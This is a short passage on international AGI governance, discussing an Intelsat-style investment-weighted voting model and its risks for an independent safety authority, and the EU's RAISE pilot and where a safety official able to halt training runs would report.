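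Other recent plans focus on member states' votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, which allocated votes according to investment and in which the United States had the largest share. That arrangement may be the only one a leading AI power would accept. Yet it would give the largest investor the most influence over any safety authority that answered to the board. For example, if only the board could dismiss the authority's head, a state with 55% of the votes could do so alone, unless the treaty also required a minimum number of countries to agree.

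In November 2025 the European Commission launched the pilot phase of a smaller project, RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers to use AI in science. Because RAISE works through existing institutions, it has no single director-general racing to finish a powerful model, and it has little need for a safety official who can halt a training run. If governments later turned it into a laboratory that built its own frontier models, they would have to choose that official's reporting line after the project already had managers, a schedule and a budget to defend.
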